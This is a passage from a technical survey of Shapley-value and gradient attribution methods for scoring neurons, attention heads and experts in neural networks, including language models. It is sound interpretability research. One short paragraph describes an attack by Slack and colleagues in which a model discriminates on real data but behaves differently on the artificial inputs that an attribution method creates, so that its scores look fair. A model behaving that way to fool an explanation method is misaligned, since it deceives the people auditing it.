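| Exact Shapley value | $2^n$ forward | Any fixed value, or another input | Divides each interaction equally | ½ | ½ |
| Gradient × activation | 1 forward, 1 backward; 1 more forward if the baseline comes from another input | Any fixed value, or another input | Uses only the gradient at the actual activations | 0 | 1 |
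| Second-order formula | 1 forward, 2 backward | Zero, or differences from another baseline | Divides second-order interactions equally and ignores higher ones | 0 | ½ |
| Integrated gradients | $m$ forward, $m$ backward for each layer, or for all layers with dials | Any fixed value, or another input | Divides each interaction by exponent | ½ | ½ |
| Conductance | $m$ forward, $m$ backward for all layers | A baseline input | Depends on how the activations change along the input path | ½ if both rise at the same rate | ½ if both rise at the same rate |
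| Expected gradients, GradientSHAP | About $m$ forward, $m$ backward, plus runs to obtain baseline activations | Many baselines | Same as integrated gradients, averaged over baselines | ½ | ½ |
| DeepSHAP | About 2 forward, 1 backward for each baseline | One or more baseline inputs | Divides credit at each step, then combines the steps | ½ | ½ |

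## What the axioms do and do not guarantee

Shapley's axioms determine a unique way to divide credit once a researcher has chosen a value function, but they do not determine which value function to choose. Two researchers who choose different value functions can therefore satisfy every axiom and still disagree about whether the same neuron helps on the same question.

### One neuron, three baselines

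Suppose a neuron activates at 2 on a legal question, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the model's output. If this is the only neuron being scored, the efficiency axiom requires its score to equal the output at its actual activation minus the output at the baseline. All the methods above agree on this score because the output is linear, but the score still depends on the baseline. It is 2 if the baseline activation is 0, and 0.5 if the baseline is 1.5.

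| Baseline | Baseline activation | Score | What the score compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +2 | This activation with no activation |
| Mean over legal questions | 2.5 | −0.5 | This activation with the usual one on legal questions |
| Swapped in from a near-copy | 2 | 0 | This question with one that differs in a detail |

All three scores are correct. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues interpret Shapley values as answers to the question "why this output rather than that one?", where "that one" is the output under the baseline (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020). The negative score in the second row means that the neuron supports the right answer less than it usually does on legal questions, not that it works against the right answer.

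Shapley scores also depend on which output is being explained. Suppose neuron A raises the log-odds of the correct answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other answers) from −0.5 to 0.5 on one question, and neuron B raises them from 4 to 7 on another. In log-odds, B contributes three times as much as A. In probability, A adds about 24 percentage points and B adds fewer than 2. If the output is only right or wrong, A changes it and B doesn't. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises the same problem for simple statistical models, whose output can be log-odds, a probability or a decision. Studies of neurons have this problem too. Onami and colleagues explain a probability, while Han and colleagues explain a difference between raw scores, so their rankings could differ even on the same model and questions.

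One reply is to treat the baseline as part of the question. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give the example of someone refused a loan, who can finish high school but can't become younger. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets no credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. Similarly, a researcher looking for legal neurons could take baselines from medical questions in the same multiple-choice format, so that neurons that respond only to the format score close to zero. Readers need to know the baseline to interpret the result, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

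### What uniqueness applies to

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness of the Shapley value does little to justify any particular explanation of a model. Shapley's theorem applies to a value function $v$, which takes a set of players, whereas researchers want to explain a model $f$, which takes numbers. Researchers can build $v$ from $f$ in many ways. Each $v$ has its own unique Shapley value, and the resulting scores are very different, so Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "meaningless" for choosing among these ways.

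The axioms can also hold for the value function $v$ but fail for the model $f$. In one of their examples, $f$ computes $y^2$ and ignores $x$. In the data, $(x, y)$ is nearly always $(1, 1)$ or $(1, 2)$, equally often, and very rarely $(5, 5)$. The average output is therefore about 2.5, and the output at $(5, 5)$ is 25. The conditional value function assigns each set of features the average output over all data that match the input on those features. Since $x = 5$ implies $y = 5$ in this data, and vice versa, either feature alone accounts for the whole increase of 22.5, and each gets 11.25. The null-player axiom holds for $v$, because knowing $x$ changes the average, but it fails for $f$, which never uses $x$.

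Applied to neurons, this value function would credit a neuron with no connection to the output if its activation helped predict the activation of a neuron that is connected. The scores would then not distinguish information that is present in the model from information that the model uses.

The conditional value function also breaks down on continuous data. If no activation value repeats exactly, knowing one neuron's activation identifies a single example. The first neuron in each order then gets all the credit, so every neuron gets the same score when averaged over all orders. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this with a diabetes model that used only three of the ten features in the data. The conditional value function also gave credit to the other seven, and after they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features scored the same. Counting nearby values as matches reduces the problem,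 but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as a match.

With a fixed baseline, a neuron that never affects the output always scores zero. Sundararajan and Najmi call this version Baseline Shapley, and it is the one that the formulas above use for neurons. Even so, infinitely many methods satisfy Shapley's axioms when the inputs are continuous, and it takes further axioms to single one out. Two of these separate Baseline Shapley from integrated gradients:

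- Demand monotonicity: if raising an activation never lowers the output, raising it never lowers that neuron's score. Baseline Shapley has this property.
- Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the activations and the baseline is zero, scores are proportional to activations. Integrated gradients has this property.

For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero, $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1$, integrated gradients gives $x_2$ all the credit, because $x_2$ is the smaller value along the whole path. If $x_2$ rises to 6, its score falls from 1 to 0, even though the output increases. Baseline Shapley gives each variable ½ in the first case and 2.5 in the second. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for the first case, but their own definition gives ½ each, since the output is zero unless both variables are present.) Sundararajan and Najmi consider neither method obviously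 better here. The axioms can't be used to choose between them, because each method satisfies an axiom that the other violates.

Satisfying an axiom doesn't make a score accurate. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, score parts of a prompt by their effect on text that a language model generates at random. Running the same set of parts twice can give two different values, so the scores may violate efficiency, the axiom that they add up to the right total. Storing the first value for each set and reusing it restores efficiency, but the stored values are still random draws, and another run could produce different scores that also add up.

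### Credit and the effect of a change

The null-player axiom guarantees that a neuron that never changes the output scores zero, but a neuron that scores zero may still change the output. Suppose $f = a + 2b - 2ab$, with both activations equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. Neuron $a$ adds 1 if it joins before $b$ and subtracts 1 if it joins after it, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet ablating $a$ would raise the output from 1 to 2. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) similarly proves that, for input features, some functions give a Shapley value of zero to a feature that is relevant to the prediction and a nonzero value to an irrelevant one.

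A positive score doesn't mean that a larger activation would increase the output. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the output is $2 - (x-1)^2$ and $x$ is 1. If $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 0, so $x$ gets a score of 2. But the output is already at its maximum, so any change to $x$ would lower it. Similarly, amplifying a high-scoring neuron to strengthen a behavior could weaken it instead.

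Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity axiom. Without it, a rule could give null players zero and divide the total equally among the other players. That rule would tell us almost nothing about a linear model in which some inputs matter more than others. Additivity excludes this rule, but the Shapley value can also divide credit equally when the model isn't additive. If the output is the product of several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, regardless of its value. This division is sensible because the product depends on all of them, but it doesn't show which feature would change the output most if it moved by a fixed amount.

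The scores also depend on which units count as players. The backup neurons from earlier, $a$ and $b$, each score ½. If we add $c$, an exact copy of $b$, the output stays the same on every input, but each neuron now scores ⅓, so $a$ loses a third of its credit. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes handling related features by dropping the symmetry axiom and using causal knowledge, for example by counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend on how much the researcher knows about the causes.

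A neuron is a more natural player than many input features because the architecture defines it, but some choices remain. In their neuron experiments, Arora and colleagues score each neuron separately at each token, while other researchers give each neuron one score for the whole text.

### Partial sets of neurons

A Shapley value depends on runs with many different sets of neurons missing, and the later layers never encountered most of these combinations in training. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Replacing only the third feature with a value from elsewhere gives the model an input that breaks this rule. The model's output on that input still affects the scores, but it may have little to do with how the model handles real data.

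The Shapley value averages a neuron's contribution over every order in which neurons can be added to the model. The neuron is equally likely to come at any position, so on average half of the others are missing when it joins. Only about 0.5% of the weight in this average falls on cases where at most 0.5% of the others are missing. Onami and colleagues ablate only 0.5% of neurons, and at 1% nearly every task failed. An exact Shapley value with a zero baseline would therefore mostly measure what a neuron adds to a model that has probably stopped working.

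This sensitivity can also be exploited. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on a method for scoring input features. The model used in the attack discriminates illegally on real data but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that the method creates, so its scores make it look fair. Even when a language model isn't designed to deceive, its behavior on inputs that never occur can change the explanation of its behavior on real ones.

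Each alternative has a drawback. Mean and swapped-in baselines keep each neuron's activation within its usual range, but the combinations are still artificial because they mix activations from different sources. The conditional value function avoids this, but it gives credit to neurons that don't affect the output. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that for images, integrated gradients produces dimmer versions of the same picture, whereas Baseline Shapley mixes real pixels with black ones. In a language model, halving all of a layer's activations still produces an unusual state, but it preserves the proportions between neurons. Gradient × activation with a zero baseline uses only the model's normal state, so it can miss the effect of removing a neuron.

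Another option is to train the model to handle missing parts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) train Steerling-8B to reconstruct text in which a marker has replaced random tokens. Because the marker appears in training, researchers can later use it to remove tokens without creating an unfamiliar input. This works for the model's inputs, not its neurons. An equivalent for neurons would have to switch them off at random during training, so it couldn't help with a model already trained without it.

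### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a user can learn about a model from attribution scores alone. The user has the scores for one input and wants to know how the output would change, for instance whether it would rise or fall, if one feature changed slightly while the others stayed the same. Bilodeau and colleagues call this counterfactual model behavior.

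They treat this as a choice between two hypotheses. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of ½, which add up to 1, and any other way of guessing without looking at the scores also gives a total of 1. The theorem is that no test based on the scores can do better:

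$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

It holds under three conditions.

- The attribution method is complete, meaning that it satisfies efficiency, and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function and baseline. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with baselines meet both requirements.
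- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline has some chance of falling outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behavior within that range, it must include models that behave that way there and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks built from ReLUs, a common piecewise-linear activation function, can do this if they are reasonably large.

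A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a feature has the value 1 and a baseline of 0, and the user asks about changes of up to 0.1. Between 0.9 and 1.1, model A computes $f(x) = x$ and model B computes $f(x) = 2 - x$, so both output 1 at the actual value. Below 0.9, each model follows a straight line to an output of 1 at the baseline. By completeness, the score is $1 - 1 = 0$ for both models, although raising the feature near 1 increases the output of A and decreases the output of B. Changing the output at the baseline could produce any other score without affecting either model's behavior near 1. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

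The gradient distinguishes A from B because it is +1 for one and −1 for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, while complete and linear methods can't.

Worst cases might be rare in practice, so they also look at averages. For models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, they show that under certain baselines the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at $x = 1$ more than a quarter of the time. They then trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method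 did well on the images.

They propose running the model on the changes of interest. If the output can't change faster than the feature, their formula implies that five random trials would detect a 1% effect from a 5% change in one feature about 92% of the time. The number of trials needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, they estimate that it takes about 20,000 trials to exceed a 90% detection rate.

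### What carries over to neurons

The theorem is about input features, but we can treat the activations of one layer as the inputs to the rest of the model. The definitions of completeness and linearity then apply unchanged, and so does the proof, though we need to check more carefully whether the theorem's conditions hold.

Neither gradient × activation nor attribution patching is complete, so the theorem doesn't cover the rankings of Onami and colleagues or Han and colleagues. That doesn't make those rankings more reliable for ablation, because the guarantee for gradients applies only to very small changes. The baseline condition can also fail when a neuron has nearly the same activation on a question and on its near-copy, because the baseline then lies inside the range of interest.

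The richness condition requires the extra assumption that the layers above the neuron could implement all the functions the proof uses. This is plausible for neurons in the middle of a model, which have many non-linear layers above them. The assumption fails for the last feed-forward block if the output is a raw score, because only a normalization step and a linear map remain. Attribution scores should therefore be more trustworthy for neurons in that block.

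The theorem also assumes that the user sees the scores for only one input. Scores for many legal questions could reveal more, because they show how the output changes as the neuron's activation varies. A domain ranking usually keeps only the average score and discards this information.

The most important difference is that Bilodeau and colleagues ask about small changes, while ablation moves a neuron all the way to its baseline. If the output is a sum of separate functions of the neurons, a complete and linear method gives each neuron a score exactly equal to the effect of ablating it. The feature scores 0 in both Model A and Model B, and ablating it would leave both outputs at 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that attribution scores are useless for predicting the effects of ablation.

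The Shapley value and integrated gradients give the same scores to neurons that can substitute for each other as to neurons that work only in combination, so researchers have to run ablations to tell them apart.

### Optimizing for the intervention

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then looking for a method that optimizes it directly. Arora and colleagues say that their method, Matryoshka attribution, does this. It starts with equal scores for all neurons. At each training step, it draws a random number $k$ and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring neurons close to their normal activations, while moving the others toward their activations on a second input. The cutoff is gradual, so the method can use gradients to adjust the scores to preserve the model's original answer. Because $k$ varies, training produces a single ranking that should work for sets of any size.

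Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their method. The first is that it learns an order, which stays the same if we add a constant to every score, so the scores don't have to satisfy completeness. This reason is weak, because adding a constant to integrated-gradients scores also preserves their order without making them more informative. The second reason, which Arora and colleagues consider much more important, is that the researcher chooses the loss and the method optimizes it. They also prove that after one step of basic gradient descent the expected scores are equivalent to a weighted form of integrated gradients, so any advantage over that form must come from further training.

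Being exempt from the theorem doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Training may not find the best one, and the partly swapped activations it uses are themselves unlike those the model normally produces. The loss must also match the intended use. The loss described here rewards sets of neurons that are enough to preserve an answer. When one neuron backs up another, either is enough, so one of them may rank low even though a researcher would have to ablate both to remove the behavior. Finding neurons for that purpose requires a loss that rewards removing the behavior.

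## Estimating Shapley values by removing neurons, heads and experts

Researchers can also estimate Shapley values without gradients, by removing neurons from the model in random orders and running it after each removal. With enough orders, the average change from removing a neuron approaches its exact Shapley value, including the effects of interactions. The value function doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be plain accuracy. Scoring the individual neurons of a large language model this way would take too many runs, so researchers who use sampling on language models score larger parts, such as attention heads.

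### Sampling random orders

The Shapley value is an average over all orders, so an average over $t$ randomly drawn orders is an unbiased estimate of it:

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big[v(S_k \cup \{i\}) - v(S_k)\big]$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of neurons still working after neuron $i$ is removed in the $k$-th order. For each order, a researcher starts with the full model, removes the neurons one at a time and records how much the output falls at each step. This gives one measurement for every neuron and takes about $n$ runs.

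When components are removed one at a time in any order, the drops in output always add up to the difference between the full model's output and the output with everything removed. The estimates therefore satisfy efficiency even after a single order, when they may be very inaccurate.

The error shrinks slowly, as the two backup neurons from earlier show. In each order, a neuron contributes 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is ½ and the standard error after $t$ orders is $1/(2\sqrt{t})$. The standard error is 0.05 after 100 orders, and halving it takes 400 orders in total. Most neurons in a real network have scores far smaller than ½, so an error of 0.05 would be much larger than the scores themselves.

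### The Neuron Shapley algorithm

Ghorbani and Zou reduce the computation by stopping partway through each order and by concentrating on the neurons that might be among the most important. They tested this mainly on Inception-v3, an image-recognition network with 17,216 filters, where they looked for the top $k = 100$. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw a random order of the filters and measure the full network's accuracy on a random batch of 128 images.
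2. Remove the filters in that order, replacing each with its mean output, and record the change in accuracy at each step.
3. When accuracy falls below a threshold, stop running the network and give every remaining filter a contribution of zero for this order.
4. Update each filter's average contribution and its variance, and compute a confidence interval for its Shapley value.
5. In the next order, measure only the filters whose intervals contain the $k$-th largest estimate. Stop when there are none left, apart from a small tolerance.

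The third step, truncation, avoids about 90% of the runs, because removing a random 10% of Inception-v3's filters is enough to ruin the network. Truncation introduces little error when the value function is accuracy, since ruined networks score about the same. It would be harder to justify for a raw output score, which may keep changing long after the model's answers have become useless.

The fifth step treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to decide which slot machines are worth playing again. A filter whose whole interval lies above or below the cutoff needs no more measurements, even if its exact value is still uncertain. The intervals come from the empirical Bernstein bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

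$$|\phi_i - \hat\phi_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,\hat\sigma_i^2}{t_i}} + \frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t_i-1)}$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of measurements of filter $i$, $\hat\sigma_i^2$ is their variance, and $R$ is the range of possible contributions, which Ghorbani and Zou set to 1.

They measured the savings on SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters. The bandit rule needed 8.7% as many measurements as plain sampling, and the two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.988.

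The formal guarantee is weaker than this agreement suggests. With Ghorbani and Zou's settings of $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the second term of the bound is about $7/t_i$, which falls to their tolerance of 0.0001 only after about 70,000 measurements. They report 3,000 orders for Inception-v3, at which point the term is still about 0.0023. By comparison, dividing the network's 74% accuracy equally among its filters would give each one only 0.00004. Under the rule, filters near the cutoff would still have needed more measurements after 3,000 orders. They describe the bounds as pessimistic, so the ranking may be much better than the bounds guarantee.

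*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) reuses both the sampling and the bandit rule in networks that learn one task after another.

### Results in image networks

Removing the ten highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing the top 30 left the network no better than chance. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

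Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters specific to one class of image, such as zebras, by changing the value function to the share of images in that class that the network recognizes. They also excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, much as Onami and colleagues later excluded neurons shared by all their tasks. For each of the four classes they report, removing the top 40 remaining filters severely damaged recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact. These sets of filters were class-specific by the definition used here, at least on those images.

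A different value function can also identify filters that lower performance. For a SqueezeNet that classified faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on a test set balanced by gender and race as the value function. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%, without retraining.

The sampled scores beat conductance, the gradient method that follows the activations along an input path. Reducing Inception-v3 to chance accuracy required removing twice as many filters when conductance ranked them. For the carousel class, removing the top 20 filters left 40% accuracy with conductance and 8% with sampling. However, the tests favored sampling because they removed filters by mean ablation and measured accuracy, just as the sampling method had done to compute its scores, whereas conductance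 explains the network's outputs on individual images. Sampling's advantage may come partly from this match and not only from how it treats interactions.

Ghorbani and Zou also report similar costs for the two methods, at 21 hours for sampling and 19 for conductance on a cluster of 100 machines. Yet they computed each filter's conductance separately. With the simplified formula of Shrikumar and colleagues, which covers every filter at once, 100 images and 50 steps would take only 5,000 forward and backward passes. Sampling took 3,000 orders of up to 1,500 removals, or about 4.5 million evaluations, each on 128 images. (Ghorbani and Zou give the total as 45 million, which doesn't match their own factors.)

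Another experiment by Ghorbani and Zou bears on the objection that removal puts a network into states that never occurred in training. They trained a second SqueezeNet with a random half of its filters switched off at each step. Its accuracy was 95% instead of 98%, its Shapley values were closer to zero, and it still worked after almost half its filters were removed, starting with the lowest-scoring. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters still destroyed its performance. A few filters can therefore be critical even in a network trained to work with many missing.

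### The cost for a language model

The table compares the compute needed for sampling and for gradient × activation on the about 1.1 million units that Onami and colleagues scored in Qwen3-8B. They considered even integrated gradients too compute-intensive at this scale, although it needs only a few dozen passes for each path.

| Method | Runs for 1.1 million units |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per example |
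| One random order | About 1.1 million forward passes per example |
| One order, stopped after 10% of removals | About 110,000 forward passes per example |
| 1,000 full orders | About 1.1 billion forward passes per example |

Researchers can draw a new question for each order instead of repeating all the orders for every question. Because Shapley values are additive, this gives an unbiased estimate of a domain's average score, but 1,000 orders would still take 1.1 billion runs. Scoring each neuron separately at every token would take even more runs, because there are more units to score. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion such units for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

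They also describe a form of sampling that takes less compute. They replace the activations of a random subset of neurons at once, rather than removing neurons one by one, so every run provides some information about every neuron. A neuron's score is the average change in output over runs that replaced it, minus the average over runs that didn't. With a fixed subset size, this score is an unbiased estimate of the neuron's individual effect only if neurons don't interact. Averaging the difference over many subset sizes, spread evenly from none of the neurons to all of them, would give the Shapley value.

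The scores are noisy because removing the other neurons in the subset also changes the output. Suppose $n$ neurons each add $c$ to the output, and every run removes a random half of them. After $m$ runs, the standard error of a neuron's score is $c\sqrt{n/m}$. With 1.1 million neurons, it would take 1.1 million runs to make the error as small as the score. A neuron with 100 times the typical effect would need only a ten-thousandth as many runs for the same relative error, if the noise stayed the same. Subset sampling can therefore find a few very influential neurons, but it can't rank the rest.

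Scoring larger parts of the model directly reduces the computation needed. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) scores the largest parts, treating whole layers as the players. Experts and attention heads are smaller, and a model may have a few hundred of them.

### Experts in Mixtral 8x7B

Mixtral 8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 32 layers has eight feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small routing network that sends each token to two of them. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) treats the 256 experts as the players. Its method, Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis, samples random orders as described above, without truncation or a bandit rule. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders, leaving out the contribution of each removed expert.

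They stored the model's parameters at 4-bit precision to speed up the runs, which still took just under nine days on one A100 graphics processor. Scoring 1.1 million units with the same number of orders, at the same speed per run, would take more than a century.

They scored the experts on nine subtasks in three domains.

| Domain | Test items | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 30 additions and 30 subtractions of 7-digit numbers, 30 multiplications of 4-digit numbers | About 90% for addition and subtraction, 55% for multiplication |
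| Language identification | 15 sentences in each of five languages | 100%, except that the model mistook 4 Spanish sentences for Latin |
| Factual knowledge | Capital cities of 20 or 30 countries (the paper gives both numbers) | 70% |

For arithmetic, they gave partial credit according to how many digits had to change to reach the correct answer.

In the first six layers, the experts that mattered for one subtask tended to matter for all of them. In the remaining 26, the experts' contributions were still highly correlated within a domain but much less so between domains. Arithmetic relied heavily on the middle layers, which contributed very little to recalling capital cities. These results suggest that the early experts are shared and the later ones more specialized.

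One early expert stood out in every domain. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference. Like neuron A in the earlier example, this expert is important but not specific to any domain.

Dixit and colleagues then tested the arithmetic scores on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems on which the model was about 65% accurate. Removing the 40 experts with the highest scores reduced accuracy to zero, while removing the 70 with the lowest reduced it by only 14%, about as much as removing one high-scoring expert. The arithmetic scores therefore carried over to a related task they weren't computed on.

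This test doesn't show that the top 40 experts are specific to arithmetic. Dixit and colleagues don't report how removing them affected language identification or factual recall, and the 40 may include the shared early experts. They also don't report the effect of removing 40 random experts, about a sixth of the total.

The lower end of the ranking is also uncertain. If the experts shared the average accuracy equally, each would get about 0.34 percentage points. If an expert's contribution varied from one order to the next with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error after 1,000 orders would be 0.32 points, almost as large as this equal share. The small number of test items adds uncertainty, since a single sentence or capital city changes a subtask's accuracy by several points.

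An expert also contains thousands of neurons, and its score doesn't show whether a few of them account for most of its effect. Dixit and colleagues scored individual neurons, but in small networks that recognize handwritten digits. In a network with 200 hidden neurons, trained without a penalty on large weights, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to 50%. In networks trained with such a penalty, it reduced accuracy to chance. Training, and not only the task, can therefore affect how concentrated the important neurons are.

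### Attention heads in BERT and RoBERTa

An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention block. BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, have 144 heads each. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2024) scores these heads on English grammar, using a method from *Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022).

The data came from BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammatical constructions with 1,000 sentence pairs each. One construction contrasts "Many girls insulted themselves" with "Many girls insulted herself". Fekete and Bjerva shuffled the pairs so that the two sentences usually differed in more than the grammatical error. They trained a classifier, along with a small set of added weights, to pick the grammatical sentence. They used the classifier's accuracy as the value function and removed a head by setting its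 output to zero.

Each construction now had a list of 144 scores, one for each head. Fekete and Bjerva grouped constructions with similar lists into ten clusters per model. Six of the clusters largely matched between the two models, and many brought together constructions that linguists also consider related. One cluster, for example, consisted mainly of sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "herself".

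Next they removed the top ten heads for each construction and measured accuracy on all the other constructions. If the constructions in a cluster depend on the same heads, accuracy should fall more inside the cluster than outside it. In BERT, this difference was significant for three of the six matching clusters. It was significant for only two of 125 random clusters, so three out of six is unlikely to be luck. For the other three, the knowledge may be spread over more than ten heads, or the clusters may mix unrelated constructions.

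The clusters are not very stable. Fekete and Bjerva repeated the grouping 100 times and measured how well the new clusters overlapped with their published ones. The average overlap, measured as purity, was 0.77 for RoBERTa but only 0.50 for BERT, compared with about 0.28 for random clusters. One BERT cluster also contained 25 of the 67 constructions, from nine different grammatical categories.

Both head studies stop removing heads in each order once fewer than half remain. Held and Yang chose this rule to emphasize what a head does when most of the network is intact. The resulting scores are not exact Shapley values. Suppose that either of two heads, among many others, can do the other's job. Each has a Shapley value of ½, but scores ¼ if only the first half of each order counts, because the other head is usually still present when it is removed. If the job instead requires both heads, each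 still has a Shapley value of ½ but scores ¾. The scores no longer add up to the right total, but they distinguish these two cases, which exact Shapley values do not.

Sampling more orders gives a more precise estimate for the chosen baseline, but the estimate still depends on that baseline. Fekete and Bjerva acknowledge that the zeros used as a baseline may themselves cause some of the damage.

### Comparing sampled values with gradient scores

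Held and Yang also compared sampled Shapley values with a gradient score in a single language model, XLM-R, which is multilingual and has 144 attention heads. They fine-tuned it on English only and wanted to find heads that interfere with other languages. Their main task was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, in 15 languages.

The gradient score came from *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019). It multiplies each head's output by a dial $\xi_h$, normally set to 1, and measures how sensitive the loss is to the dial:

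$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

This is the absolute value of gradient × activation with a zero baseline, added up over the head's output and averaged over examples.

For each language, Held and Yang removed the four to nine heads, out of 144, that had negative Shapley values. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.59 percentage points. Removing the same number of heads with the lowest gradient scores raised it by about 0.4 points (calculated from their results for each language). One head had a positive Shapley value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages.

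The gradient score was at a disadvantage in this test because it takes absolute values, which discards the sign. A head that hurts accuracy can get the same score as one that helps, so the method can't identify the harmful heads. Held and Yang didn't test a signed version of gradient × activation, which might have narrowed the gap.

They also removed heads one at a time, starting with the lowest score, until none were left. Averaged over all stages, accuracy was only 0.6 points higher with their Shapley estimates than with the gradient score. The largest gap was 12.2 points, with 44% of the heads remaining. Plain sampling, without truncation or a bandit rule, did about one point worse on average than the gradient score. A noisy estimate of the Shapley value can therefore be less useful than an approximation that takes little compute.

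The Shapley estimates took several days on one graphics processor and about 98 times as much computation as the gradient scores. Held and Yang compare the results of pruning but don't report how closely the two sets of scores agree.

No published study appears to compare sampled Shapley values with gradient scores for individual neurons in the same language model. In the closest work, Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with subset sampling on feed-forward neurons in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most influential neurons with far less computation. But they defined a neuron's influence as the effect of replacing only that neuron's activation, which attribution patching is designed to approximate. Their result supports using gradients to predict the effects of single ablations, but does not show how well gradients approximate Shapley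 values when neurons interact.

A smaller experiment could address this directly by treating only a few hundred high-scoring neurons as players and leaving all the others switched on. Each removal order would then take only a few hundred runs. The resulting Shapley values would describe how those neurons share credit within an otherwise intact model, but would miss any backup neurons outside the selected group.

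## From neuron scores to layer scores

Researchers sometimes need to choose whole layers instead of individual neurons, for example to prune a layer or to read information from it. They can score the neurons and combine the scores within each layer, or they can treat layers as the players in the Shapley calculation. The two approaches can rank layers differently, and a ranking built from neuron scores also depends on how the researcher combines them.

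### Combining the scores within a layer

Let $\phi_j$ be the attribution score of neuron $j$, and let layer $\ell$ contain $n_\ell$ neurons. There are four simple ways to score the layer:

- Signed sum: $\sum_{j\in\ell}\phi_j$
- Sum of absolute values: $\sum_{j\in\ell}|\phi_j|$
- Mean: $\frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_{j\in\ell}\phi_j$
- Count: the number of the layer's neurons that rank in the top fraction of the whole model, such as the top 0.5%

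In the made-up example below, each method puts a different layer first. The count uses the five highest-scoring neurons in the model.

| Layer | Neuron scores | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Mean | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, −5, 1 | 1 | **11** | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | **8** | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | **3** |

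Layer 1 has the lowest signed sum because its scores of 5 and −5 cancel. The signed sum is a reasonable measure of whether a layer helps on balance, but it is misleading for a researcher who wants to find influential neurons, since layer 1 contains the two most influential ones in the model. The sum of absolute values avoids this problem. However, if thousands of neurons have no real effect, it adds up the small errors in their scores, which would largely cancel in a signed sum.

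Layer 3 has the highest signed sum only because it has eight neurons. The mean corrects for width, but it ranks layer 2 first because of a single neuron. The feed-forward layers of Qwen3-8B are all equally wide, so width doesn't affect comparisons among them. It does affect comparisons with the model's attention blocks, which have half as many units each.

One extreme score can dominate a sum or a mean. Counting the neurons above a cutoff limits each neuron's influence, but it leaves out every neuron below the cutoff, and the result can change when the cutoff moves. If we counted only the top two neurons in the table, layers 1 and 2 would have one each, and layer 4 would have none.

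### Averaging over tokens and examples

Researchers usually average each neuron's scores over many examples before combining them by layer. For a signed sum the order of these steps doesn't matter, because the sum of the averages equals the average of the sums. For absolute values it does:

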